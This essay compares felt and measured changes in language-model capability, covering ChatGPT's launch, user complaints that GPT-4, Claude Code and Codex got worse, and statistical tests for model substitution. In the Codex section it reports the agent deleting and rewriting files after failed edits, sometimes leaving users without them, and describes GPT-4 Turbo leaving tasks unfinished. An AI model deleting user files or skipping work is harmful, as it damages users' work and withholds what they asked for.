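OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reports that more than a million people signed up within six days. Most of them had probably never used a similar language model, so they had nothing to compare it with, blind or otherwise. The launch is still the best-known example of people feeling a jump in AI capability. ChatGPT was far more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020, but test scores suggest that most of the improvement had come months earlier, in models that relatively few people tried.

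### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Customers joined a waitlist and then sent text to the model through OpenAI's API, which connects it to other software, or through a web page called the Playground. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported results with examples in the prompt. The model came within a few points of human performance on one set of reading questions, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

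In March 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Customers could use a model of this kind under the name text-davinci-001. That year OpenAI also released code-davinci-002, a stronger model trained on both text and computer code, for programming. It then trained that model to follow instructions and called the result text-davinci-002. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) described how these models were developed from one another, but noted that OpenAI had not explained how its training of the GPT-3.5 series differed from that of GPT-3.

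The new models belonged to what OpenAI later called the GPT-3.5 series. It had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared, as AIwire (2022) pointed out, so developers could use one of these models for months and think it was GPT-3. On 28 November 2022 OpenAI added text-davinci-003. Even a company that had supplied human feedback for its training still counted it as part of the old family, in a review called Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

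ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI (2022) said it had started with a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, then trained it for conversation with nearly the same methods as InstructGPT. People could use it free on a website, without programming. By March 2023 developers could also use ChatGPT's model through the API, as gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, but only to paying ChatGPT subscribers, who had a usage cap, and to developers on a waitlist.

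### When the scores rose

*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later compared all these models on the same tests with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and guessing would score 25%. ARC-Challenge has difficult school science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | What it was | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA |
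|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 61.5 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 with instruction training | 46.7 | 53.2 | 68.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | Base of the GPT-3.5 series | 69.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 with instruction training | 62.1 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 with reinforcement learning | 63.7 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | ChatGPT's model, March 2023 | 66.6 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
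| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 83.7 | 94.9 | 92.3 |

On these tests, code-davinci-002 had already made 69% to 78% of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each score changed by less than three points between that model and the one behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 then added 9 to 17 points.

The MMLU score for the original GPT-3 is probably too low, because Zheng and colleagues required each model to write out its answer and gave no credit for unusable output. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports 43.9% for GPT-3. With that starting score, code-davinci-002 still made 63% of the gain, but the improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-001 shrinks from about 12 points to 3. The ChatGPT row is also only a stand-in for the original release, because it describes the version developers had in March 2023, and OpenAI may have changed the model since November 2022.

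Mathematics may be an exception to the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) lists scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, of 66.6% for code-davinci-002, 55.4% for text-davinci-002 and 74.9% for gpt-3.5-turbo. Someone used to text-davinci-002 might have noticed a real improvement when they asked ChatGPT a maths question. But Fu and colleagues tested only gpt-3.5-turbo themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-3.5 a score of only 57.1% on the same problems, though OpenAI apparently didn't ask the model to reason step by step, whereas Fu and colleagues did.

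GPT-4 also did better in exams than GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, around the top 10% of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), placed GPT-4 lower, at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. The 85-point gain doesn't depend on the comparison group.

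### What post-training changed

GPT-3 often treated a request as the start of a longer document. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story ideas, while InstructGPT began the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but the problem was common. Ye and colleagues found that on most of the datasets they tried, GPT-3 rarely gave a usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as "Answer".

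Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, made InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings.
3. The researchers trained the first model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding the answers that the second model rated highly.

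The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors' tastes had shaped the training, but contractors who had taken no part in it had similar preferences.

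The 1.3-billion-parameter model very probably knew less than the original. In the paper that introduced MMLU, three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. The instruction training mostly taught models how to respond to a request, and it could make them worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the third step. The table shows a similar drop, with text-davinci-002 scoring seven points lower on MMLU than the model OpenAI made it from.

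Preferences and test scores can rank the same upgrades differently. Raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, but in a blind comparison by OpenAI they chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 only 70.2% of the time. On MMLU, GPT-4 gained 17 points and text-davinci-001 gained between 3 and 12. The comparison is rough because the two preference tests used different prompts and text-davinci-001 was not exactly the model that the first group of raters judged. It still suggests that a user could easily notice the smaller gain in knowledge more than the larger one, because it came with a much bigger change in how the model responded. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it warned that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be "subtle" in casual conversation.

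The standard tests also missed some real improvements. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the tests mostly cover classification and question answering, which accounted for only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57%.

Some tests also penalised a model for answering as a person would. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo a reading test in which it had to reproduce the expected answer exactly. It scored about 28%, partly because it tended to answer in full sentences. Its score rose to about 64% when they gave it three examples of the required format.

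Scale AI's comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shows that the way a user writes prompts can affect whether a newer model seems better. The company had both models classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about equal to the older one's accuracy with examples. A customer who always included examples would have missed this improvement.

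### OpenAI's low expectations

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to cause a sensation. Heaven interviewed members of the team for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. Sandhini Agarwal said they had thought of it as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology. They also hoped public feedback would help them fix its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist at the company, said they had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

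There were some signs before the launch that people would like ChatGPT. OpenAI gave it to a small group of testers, and Fedus recalled that about 10% of them used it every day (The Verge, 2024). Two friends of the team, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw the testers' habits as a hint that the product might last. At the time, OpenAI gave itself two weeks to prepare the release.

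These recollections may exaggerate how unexpected the success was, since that makes a better story than a careful plan. They do fit OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT as a free preview with a long list of its faults. But calling the technology two years old understates how much it had improved. The methods and basic design went back to GPT-3, but the underlying model had finished training that year and scored far higher than the 2020 version. The staff had been working with the stronger models for months, so they had probably stopped finding them surprising.

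People outside OpenAI were still surprised when they tested its models. Bommarito and Katz had spent thousands of hours over two decades on similar problems in legal AI. In December 2022 they gave text-davinci-003 the multiple-choice part of a practice bar exam. With the best of seven kinds of prompt, it answered 50.3% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. It reached the passing rate in two of the seven subjects. They wrote that this significantly exceeded their expectations.

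Bommarito and Katz used the API, not ChatGPT, so the chat interface does not explain their reaction. They might have been nearly as surprised by text-davinci-002, which was available some months earlier and scored only 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the model they used. This is one case, but it suggests that even specialists with good reason to follow the technology could miss a large improvement until something drew their attention to it.

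### Late detection or a real change?

The scores support the view that the public overestimated the jump in capability in November 2022, having missed the real one earlier. Customers could already use models with about the same knowledge as ChatGPT, and OpenAI had built ChatGPT with methods it had published in March. If excitement had followed capability, it should have peaked earlier in 2022 and again with GPT-4.

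Sign-up numbers don't show what people believed about ChatGPT's capability. Many people who tried it concluded only that AI could do much more than they had realised, and they were right. Anyone who inferred that AI had only just gained those abilities was mistaken. Someone whose idea of AI came from GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions in 2020 would have been especially likely to make this mistake, because they hadn't tried the models released between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

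Defenders of the public's impression can reply that an ability hardly matters until people can use it. Lacker's and Gwern's experiments had shown that getting good answers from GPT-3 took practice, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. ChatGPT answered ordinary questions from people who knew nothing about prompts, and they could correct it or ask for more. For a student or an office worker, getting a model they could use was a larger change than any change in MMLU scores.

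This reply is right about usefulness, and it explains the reaction better than the scores do, but it doesn't show a jump in capability. Most of what changed in November was the elicitation gap. OpenAI had done the elicitation in advance, through post-training and a chat window, so users no longer had to. ChatGPT was a jump in capability over the original GPT-3, but probably only a modest step beyond the best models OpenAI's customers already had.

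It is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to the training and how much to the free website. Text-davinci-003 had similar training and caused no comparable excitement, but it came out only two days before ChatGPT. Text-davinci-002 is a better comparison because customers had used it for months. It could also follow instructions, though not as well, so the lack of similar excitement about it suggests that price and ease of access mattered a lot.

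### Who was forming impressions

Before ChatGPT, most first-hand opinions of these models came from developers, researchers and enthusiasts with API accounts. They were in a good position to notice a jump because they wrote their own prompts and some had used several generations of models. To some extent they did notice, and by November 2022 Scale AI was describing it as well known that text-davinci-002 was very good at classification if the prompt contained examples. But these users couldn't tell from the models' names that OpenAI had replaced the underlying model, and their opinions rarely reached a wider public.

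After the launch, most of the people giving opinions were newcomers. Their impressions were far better evidence than the earlier group's about whether ordinary people could use such a model. But few of them had tried the earlier models, so their impressions provided hardly any evidence about how much it had improved, no matter how many people shared them.

People who knew both kinds of model could make finer distinctions. In May 2023, the writer Matt Webb, quoted by Willison (2023), compared them as if they were wines. He found gpt-3.5-turbo "smooth and agreeable", though perhaps lacking depth, and text-davinci-003 "spicy and tight". He was describing their manner. Ye and colleagues found that the two models performed about equally well on most of the tasks they tested.

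## Whether models had got worse when users said so

Developers who didn't notice in 2022 that OpenAI had improved the model they were using could have missed a decline too. Companies change their models, servers and surrounding software without renaming the product, so a user who thinks a model has "got dumber" can't easily check. But in several cases the company or an outsider investigated.

### GPT-4 in the summer of 2023

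By June 2023 many users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse. On 13 July Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied it on Twitter, saying each version was smarter than the last. He guessed that people who used the model more heavily were noticing faults they had previously missed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters became harder to please even when the models had not changed, which gives his guess some support.

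A few days later Chen, Zaharia and Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which seemed to prove the users right. They compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March and June. When they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

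Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, though neither could tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested numbers that were not prime, and concluded that the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "not prime".

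Formatting explained the programming result. The June version put marks around its code that many websites use to display code neatly, and the researchers had tried to run the whole answer, including the marks. When they later removed the extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version 52%.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also repeated the number test with 500 primes and 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The March version had evidently been doing more than guessing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against the original figures than against the revised ones. Accuracy fell partly because the June version less often reasoned step by step when asked to. A different prompt might have restored the reasoning, and there is little practical reason to test for primes with a language model.

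The users were right that GPT-4 had changed. The study does not show that it had become less capable overall, and the results on code suggest that it had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can still be a serious problem for people who have built prompts and software around the old version. A program that expected plain code from GPT-4 would have broken in June, even if the code itself was good.

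### "Laziness" in late 2023

Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, users complained that GPT-4 left work unfinished, for example by writing half a program with a comment telling them to fill in the rest. In December ChatGPT's official account acknowledged the complaints and said that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November, had not intended the behaviour and was looking into it.

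Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. One developer found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers when told it was December, but another could not reproduce the result. The idea still came up in a 2026 Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage.

Paul Gauthier, who makes the coding tool aider, measured the problem more carefully in *Unified Diffs Make GPT-4 Turbo 3X Less Lazy* (2023). He gave the model 89 tasks that involved reorganising long pieces of code. It left placeholder comments in 12 of them and scored 20%. When he asked for the changes as unified diffs, a common format for recording edits, it left placeholders in only four and scored 61%. The model could do much of the work it was skipping, so the laziness was largely an elicitation gap.

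In January 2024 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce laziness, but on Gauthier's test it seemed lazier than the November version. Users' complaint was correct, since OpenAI accepted it and an outsider could measure the problem. OpenAI never fully explained the cause, and its first remedy may not have worked.

### Server faults in 2025

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 used a router that sent each question to either a faster or a more thorough model. The day after the launch in August 2025, Altman said that the router had been broken for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. People who tried GPT-5 during those hours may have been judging a weaker model than they thought.

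*LLM Day-to-Day Degradation* summarises Anthropic's account of a longer episode that month. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 mistakenly went to servers set up for much longer texts. A change on 29 August made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users received at least one degraded answer.

The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server would probably be sent there again. One user could therefore get bad answers all afternoon while another, using the same product for the same kind of work, saw nothing wrong. Both accounts would have been accurate, so neither user had good reason to dismiss the other's.

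A separate fault corrupted the way some servers chose the next piece of text. It could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious errors into code, so a user could tell from one such answer that something was wrong.

Many people suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it never intentionally lowered quality because of demand and that the bugs were unrelated. Outsiders could not check this, but stray Thai characters fit a software fault very well and would be an unlikely result of quiet cost-cutting.

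### Codex in the autumn of 2025

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when the company launched GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's own use of the product and its main business figures showed no decline, but it assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. They went through more than 100 reports a day. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, described the results. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. It did find several smaller problems:

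- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. The team noticed this by testing each type of hardware and by studying which users stopped using Codex, and then removed the hardware.
- When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary and continued. Tests confirmed that performance fell each time this happened in a session, and a growing share of sessions used the feature.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again. If something interrupted it in between, the user could be left without the file.
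- The model sometimes retried a slow task with longer and longer time limits, although Codex's general response times had improved.
- A bug could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence. OpenAI thought it had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The last figure helps explain how a product can attract many true complaints without getting much worse on average. 0.25% of a million sessions is 2,500, and an answer that suddenly switches to Korean is easy to remember and share.

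The team also tested every version of the Codex software from 0.40 onwards, two months of changes to the prompt, and the effect of web search, and found no decline from any of them. It discovered that OpenAI had been adding two unnecessary newline characters to each request, but these made no difference.

Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler setups worked better. Someone whose conversations had grown longer and whose setup had grown more complicated could have got worse results from the same model. They would have been right that their results had declined, but their own habits would have been part of the cause.

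The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer John Zachary Fitch, describes how a security measure in Codex removed certain settings before it ran other programs on the user's computer. Some programs need those settings to find fast mathematical libraries or the graphics processor. Without the settings, these programs silently switched to much slower methods instead of crashing. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken about 0.24 seconds took 2.71, or 11 times as long. Fitch says that some work on graphics processors was 100 to 300 times slower.

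Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In the release note, which Fitch reproduces, OpenAI thanks Fitch for the investigation, so the fault was clearly real. Its importance is less certain, because Fitch calls it the main obstacle to Codex managing teams of subordinate agents, but OpenAI does not say this in the note.

This fault also can't explain the earliest complaints, because the first affected version came out on 1 October, two weeks after complaints began to increase. It slowed the programs that Codex ran, not the model itself, and only on certain setups. It may have caused some of the slow tasks that OpenAI attributed to the model's persistence. Users who said "Codex feels slow" were describing it accurately, but those who thought OpenAI had weakened the model were wrong about the cause.

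### What a daily tracker can detect

Several outsiders have tried to settle such arguments by giving a product the same test every day. Marginlab runs Claude Code on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro each day. It uses the ordinary product instead of its own harness, so it can detect faults in the software as well as the model.

Fifty tasks are not many. If a model succeeds on 54% of them on average, luck alone will keep its daily score within

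1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.138,

or 13.8 percentage points, of that average on 95% of days. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the same threshold for a day's results, 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. If Claude Code suddenly became ten points worse, a single day's result would pass the daily threshold only about three times in ten. And since the test allows a 5% rate of false alarms, a tracker that checked every day would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

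In late January 2026, Marginlab reported that Claude Code, then running Opus 4.5, had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs, and called the decline statistically significant. The formula above gives a threshold of 3.8 points for 655 runs, and the four-point fall just exceeds it.

But that calculation treats the 58% as exactly right. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter pointed out that the baseline was itself a measurement and also subject to luck. Suppose it came from another 655 runs. The threshold for the difference between the two would then be

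1.96 × √[(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 655] = 0.054,

or 5.4 points, and a four-point fall would not pass. Others in the discussion asked why the graph began on 8 January and whether that had been an unusually good period. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day.

Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied in the discussion that a fault in the harness had entered the product on 26 January and that the team had removed it on 28 January. So there was a real problem at about the time people were arguing about the graph, but it probably does not account for the whole reported decline. A four-point fall over 655 runs is about 26 extra failures. The fault was present for at most three days, or 150 runs, so to cause all 26 it would have had to lower the success rate by more than 17 points on those days.

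Many commenters believed that Anthropic switched to a cheaper model when its servers were busy. The programmer antirez argued that Marginlab's scores should then jump between two levels, one for each model, and that its graph did not show this pattern. This is a reasonable argument against long switches but a weaker one against brief ones, because Marginlab ran its test only once a day.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* describes a similar tracker that asks Claude 50 graduate-level science questions twice a day. Its maintainers had to delete 27 results, 21 of them because the account had reached its usage limit or the servers had partly failed. If they had left those results in, the graph would have shown declines that had nothing to do with the quality of Claude's answers.

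### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the best-documented case, users began complaining in early March that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Started | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | The model thought less before answering |
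| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | The model lost track of why it had made earlier choices |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users in the product about the change and let them switch back, but most did not, even after it added more reminders. They complained instead, and Anthropic eventually decided it had made the wrong choice.

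The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and sends it again with each message. A temporary store called a cache makes this cheap, but after an hour the cache has expired. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that resuming a very long session could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance in one message (cited in InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

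With every later message in the session, a bug made Claude Code delete more of the model's record of what it had been trying to do, though the model kept working. Each deletion also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this caused a seemingly unrelated complaint from other users, that their allowances were running out too fast.

The third change came with the launch of Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. Anthropic added an instruction to keep messages between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

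Anthropic's tests and staff missed the second and third changes for different reasons. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff using the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which automated tests rarely include. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Many staff were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Once Anthropic started looking for the bug, finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

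Sessions of this kind were rare in tests but common among some users. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. In this case, long personal use revealed a bug that fixed tests could not, including any tracker that started every task in a new session, however large its sample.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks before release, and the evaluations it chose showed no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit immediately.

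Users probably did not sense that 3% drop directly. By the method used earlier for ten-point differences, reliably telling a 58% success rate from a 55% one would take about 4,300 tries of each version, and the limit was in force for only four days. Users may well have noticed the shorter messages. Some may also have seen a much larger drop in their own work than the one in the evaluation, or may have been reacting to Opus 4.7 itself, which came out the same day.

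According to rentierdigital, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, tried to document the decline in a report filed on 2 April, using data from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Two of Anthropic's three changes were in force by then. Cherny, posting as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but replied that a February change which hid the model's reasoning affected only the display. That may have been true, but Laurenzo had correctly reported a problem three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation.

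Fortune (2026) thought the admission would add to speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with its account, since the models were the same and developers using them through the API were unaffected. But it had knowingly accepted a small loss of intelligence in the product in return for speed, and most customers see only the product. Users who said Claude Code had got worse were right, though as far as anyone has established, those who said Anthropic had replaced or weakened the model were wrong.

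### Three later complaints

OpenAI had a similar but much shorter episode in May 2026. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on 15 May that his team was investigating complaints of worse performance from GPT-5.5. The next day he said the team had found and fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over about 48 hours. The users were probably right that the model had got worse, but OpenAI did not say what the issues were or how large an effect they had, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse it got.

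That admission doesn't confirm the complaints that came before and after it. Later in May, users said Codex was repeating the same wrong edits, inventing file names and using up their allowances faster, according to aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints*. These symptoms are specific, and some resemble ones that turned out to have real causes in Claude Code. But OpenAI did not confirm a decline, and the reports remain unexplained.

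Users went from praising GPT-6 Astra to complaining about it within days of its release in September, even though, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it had launched with scores as high as 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. A user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), said that Chinese-speaking users were the worst affected and that many believed OpenAI was sending their questions to weaker models. Some users reported an improvement after an app update on 15 September.

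The article offered no measurements to support this suspicion. The improvement was weak evidence for it, because it may only have been regression to the mean. The suspicion was not absurd, since a router had failed before, at the launch of GPT-5, but neither OpenAI nor an independent tester had shown that it was true of Astra.

The complaints about Gemini in October are harder still to assess. Walker (2026), in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*, quoted Reddit users who said all of Google's models had become worse after the company introduced low, medium and high thinking levels. One said the Pro model now gave short summaries like the cheaper Flash model. Another complained about images from Flash-Lite, an even cheaper model. Walker's poll on whether Gemini had got worse had two votes at the time, one for "yes" and one for "not sure".

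Google had recently announced new limits for people who used Gemini free or on its cheapest plan. Some of them may therefore have been using a smaller model than before, or using the same one less, and would have been right that the service had got worse. The limits wouldn't explain the complaints from customers on more expensive plans. Walker cited no test and no response from Google, so there was no good evidence that the models themselves had or hadn't got worse.

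### Testing which model answers

Users who suspect that one model has been secretly swapped for another can sometimes test for it. The Ifeng article recommended a web page that gives GPT-6 Astra three challenges involving random numbers, then uses the replies to guess which GPT model actually answered. This is sound in principle, because language models are bad at being random and each tends to favour certain numbers. But the article gave no error rate for the page, and a single reply is a very small sample.

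*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a company that offers an open model through an API is serving the model its developer released. Because the model is open, a tester can run a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and the copy several times, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

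To measure the difference, the researchers used a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a rule, *k*, that says how similar two answers are. In their best test, *k* was based on how many characters matched, position by position. If *x* and *x′* are two answers from the API, and *y* and *y′* are two from the trusted copy, the squared discrepancy is

average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

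If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should be as alike as answers from the same source, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose the prompt asks for either 3 or 7, and let *k* be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers 7 half the time, and the API answers 7 on 70% of tries. Two answers from the API then match 58% of the time, two from the copy match 50% of the time, and an answer from the API matches one from the copy 50% of the time. The result is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. The tester can then shuffle the answers between the two sources many times to see how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

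The test typically caught 77.4% of the alterations the researchers tried, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. Users often suspect one of these alterations, quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the released model.

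Secret or accidental changes to served models do therefore happen. But a changed model isn't necessarily worse, and these were open models served by other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders have no trusted copy to compare with the served version. They can save answers from one month and compare them with answers from the next, which could show that something had changed but not whether it had got worse.

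A dishonest company could also make substitution hard to detect by doing it only some of the time. If it serves a different model for a fraction *f* of requests, the squared discrepancy shrinks to *f*² of its full size, so substituting a tenth of requests leaves only a hundredth of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text were weak against subtle or partial substitution. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token work better, but many companies don't reveal those.

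Even a perfect test of the API would have missed the most important confirmed case. The faults users complained about were in Claude Code, and Anthropic's API worked normally throughout March and April 2026.

### How often the complaints were right

Of the eleven episodes in the table, eight involved a real change that a company or outside researchers confirmed.

| Complaint | What had changed |
|---|---|
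| GPT-4, mid-2023 | A new version behaved differently |
| GPT-4 Turbo, late 2023 | The model left work unfinished, for reasons never fully explained |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The router broke |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Servers misdirected requests and corrupted answers |
| Codex, September–October 2025 | Several small faults, and users' own habits |
| Claude Code, January 2026 | The harness had a fault for about two days |
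| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Lower effort, lost reasoning and a length limit |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, mid-May 2026 | Two unspecified issues |
| Codex, late May 2026 | Nothing established |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Nothing established |
| Gemini, October 2026 | New usage limits, but no established decline in the models |

Users were much better at noticing a change than at identifying its cause. Their most common explanation was that the company had secretly switched to a cheaper or weaker model to save money, but none of the eight investigations found this. The cause was usually the harness, the servers or a setting. In most cases the model could still do what it had done before if someone ran it properly, but the gap between what it could do and what users got from it (the elicitation gap) had grown. The complaints were often accurate about the product, but most were wrong that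 the model's capability had fallen.

Eight out of eleven almost certainly overstates how often users were right. Companies mostly publish investigations when they have found a problem, and few people remember complaints that led nowhere. The companies were also investigating themselves, and might have been slow to report that they had deliberately made a model worse to save money. In the Hacker News discussion, a developer of another AI product said that heavy users always claimed the model was getting worse, even when every measurement showed otherwise. Several times the developer had announced an improvement before it had reached the product, and users had immediately written in to say that the old performance was back.

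## Whether felt leaps between model generations match measured ones

People who complain that a model has got worse are usually comparing it with the same product a few weeks earlier. Someone judging a leap between generations has to compare a new model with one they may have last used months or years ago. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, impressions and measurements seemed to disagree, and later evidence helps explain why.

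### A security start-up that stopped noticing improvement

In March 2025 Dean Valentine, a co-founder of the security start-up ZeroPath, published a post on the forum LessWrong called "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". In *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, Romero (2025) thought the complaint deserved extra attention because it came from an optimist.

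ZeroPath uses AI models to search its customers' code for security flaws. In 2024 it replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of its service, and scores on its own early benchmark immediately began to approach the maximum. The next two versions of Claude brought a small gain and then a smaller one. No other new model that Valentine tried, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the scores or helped the developers find more flaws. Founders of other AI start-ups told Valentine much the same about their own fields.

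This was better evidence than most hands-on impressions, because the team had a private benchmark and a commercial interest in finding better models. But Valentine drew a much wider conclusion from it, that models had barely improved since August 2024 at taking on new tasks or a larger share of people's intellectual work.

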